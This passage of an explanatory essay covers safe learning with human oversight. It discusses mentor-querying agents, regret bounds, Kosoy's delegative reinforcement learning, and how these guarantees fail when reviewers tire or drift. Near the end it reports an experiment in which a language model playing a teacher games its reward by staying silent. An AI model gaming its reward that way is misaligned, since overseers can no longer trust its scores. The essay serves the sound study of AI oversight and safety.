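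The first three theorems still apply, because the record of who made each decision is part of the history. But they guarantee only that the program will come to act as the lax reviewer would at that point. Fairness can also fail in a way that helps. The testers of Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, so a program that asked less often might keep them alert.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

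Most learning algorithms with regret guarantees try every action, which is unacceptable if an action might delete a database that has no backup. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, no algorithm can tell them apart without outside information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent get this information from an overseer, called a mentor.

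They describe each state by n numbers and assume that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states. If P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state and π is the mentor's rule, then for any two states s and s′

‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where the left side is the total variation distance. Using the mentor's action from a nearby state therefore changes the outcome only slightly.

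The agent has a learner that predicts the mentor's action. It follows the prediction only if it has stored an example of the mentor taking the same action in a state within distance r of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. It also asks at random times to keep training the learner.

This example leaves out constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, with n = 1 and L = 1, the agent sets r to 0.001 and asks at random about 32,000 times. The learner makes about 32 wrong predictions. Each one that the agent follows adds at most 0.001 to the chance of ending up in worse states than the mentor would, so the total added chance is at most about 0.03. If the reward is at most 1 point per step, ending up in worse states loses at most a million points, so the expected loss is at most about 32,000 points.

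In general, the regret and the number of questions after T steps are both at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each starts from the same state and works separately. An agent that ruins the project early therefore keeps losing reward relative to the mentor. Both per-step averages fall to zero, but very slowly if n is large. With ten numbers in the state, the formula gives about 534,000 for a million steps, and the averages take 10²² steps to fall to 10%.

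### The mentor must follow a fixed rule

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action is a fixed function of the current state alone, and that this function belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that without some limit of this kind, any algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

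The assumption is stricter than the Markov property, since it also rules out a reviewer who randomly misses one fault in ten.

Engineers could account for some kinds of memory by adding information to the state, such as the number of cases the reviewer has handled that day. But each addition raises n, and going from one number to two raises the formula's value for a million steps from 32,000 to 100,000. The rule must also vary smoothly enough to satisfy the similarity assumption, which excludes a reviewer who suddenly starts approving dangerous changes after the fiftieth case.

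A tired reviewer may approve a dangerous command, and if the state leaves out fatigue, the agent will store that approval permanently. The distance check will then not stop the agent from running similar commands that its learner wrongly predicts the reviewer would approve. Drift causes a similar problem. Suppose the reviewer has always let the agent delete old log files, but a new regulation requires the company to keep them. The agent still has nearby examples of approval and a learner trained on them, so it may continue to delete the files. Its random questions would eventually reveal the change, but the theorem doesn't limit the losses before then, because no single rule fits all of the reviewer's answers.

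The method is not yet practical even for a mentor with a fixed rule. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it requires the agent to observe the full state and to measure perfectly how similar two states are. Some of its calculations also take a lot of computation.

### Doing better than the overseer

An agent that matches the overseer also matches the overseer's mistakes. If a reviewer misses half of all faults, a program that misses the same half has zero regret relative to the reviewer. Engineers still have to measure how well the reviewer performs to know how many faults will get through.

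*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead bounds regret relative to the best possible policy. The overseer, here called an advisor, can be mediocre, as long as in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes an optimal action with some minimum probability, such as 10%. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It plans with one of them, but takes the planned action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor has some chance of taking that action. Otherwise it lets the advisor act.

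For a discount factor γ, the regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) as a share of the largest possible value, and the number of questions grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With ten hypotheses, two actions and a minimum probability of 10%, the regret bound is vacuous until the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds about 28 million steps, if we ignore a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify.

The advisor's response may be random, but it must depend only on the current state, so this guarantee also fails if the advisor has memory or its behavior drifts. Rare mistakes are also more dangerous for Kosoy's agent than for one that follows the minimum rule. If a tired advisor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a fatal action, Kosoy's agent may treat that action as safe and take it every time. An agent that follows the minimum rule and keeps the true model would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance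 of taking it on its own.

The minimum rule could also help an agent that pursues its own reward. Developers of language models often penalise an agent for departing too far from a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail if the imitator averages over its models. In an unfamiliar situation, such an imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, and the agent can exploit this. In the experiment, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies were positive. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. Switching to silence used up much of its total allowed KL divergence, but staying silent afterwards added very little.

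An imitator that follows the minimum rule would prevent this, provided it keeps the true model. It never assigns an action a higher probability than the overseer does, so an agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the overseer. The researchers could not test this because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator efficiently.
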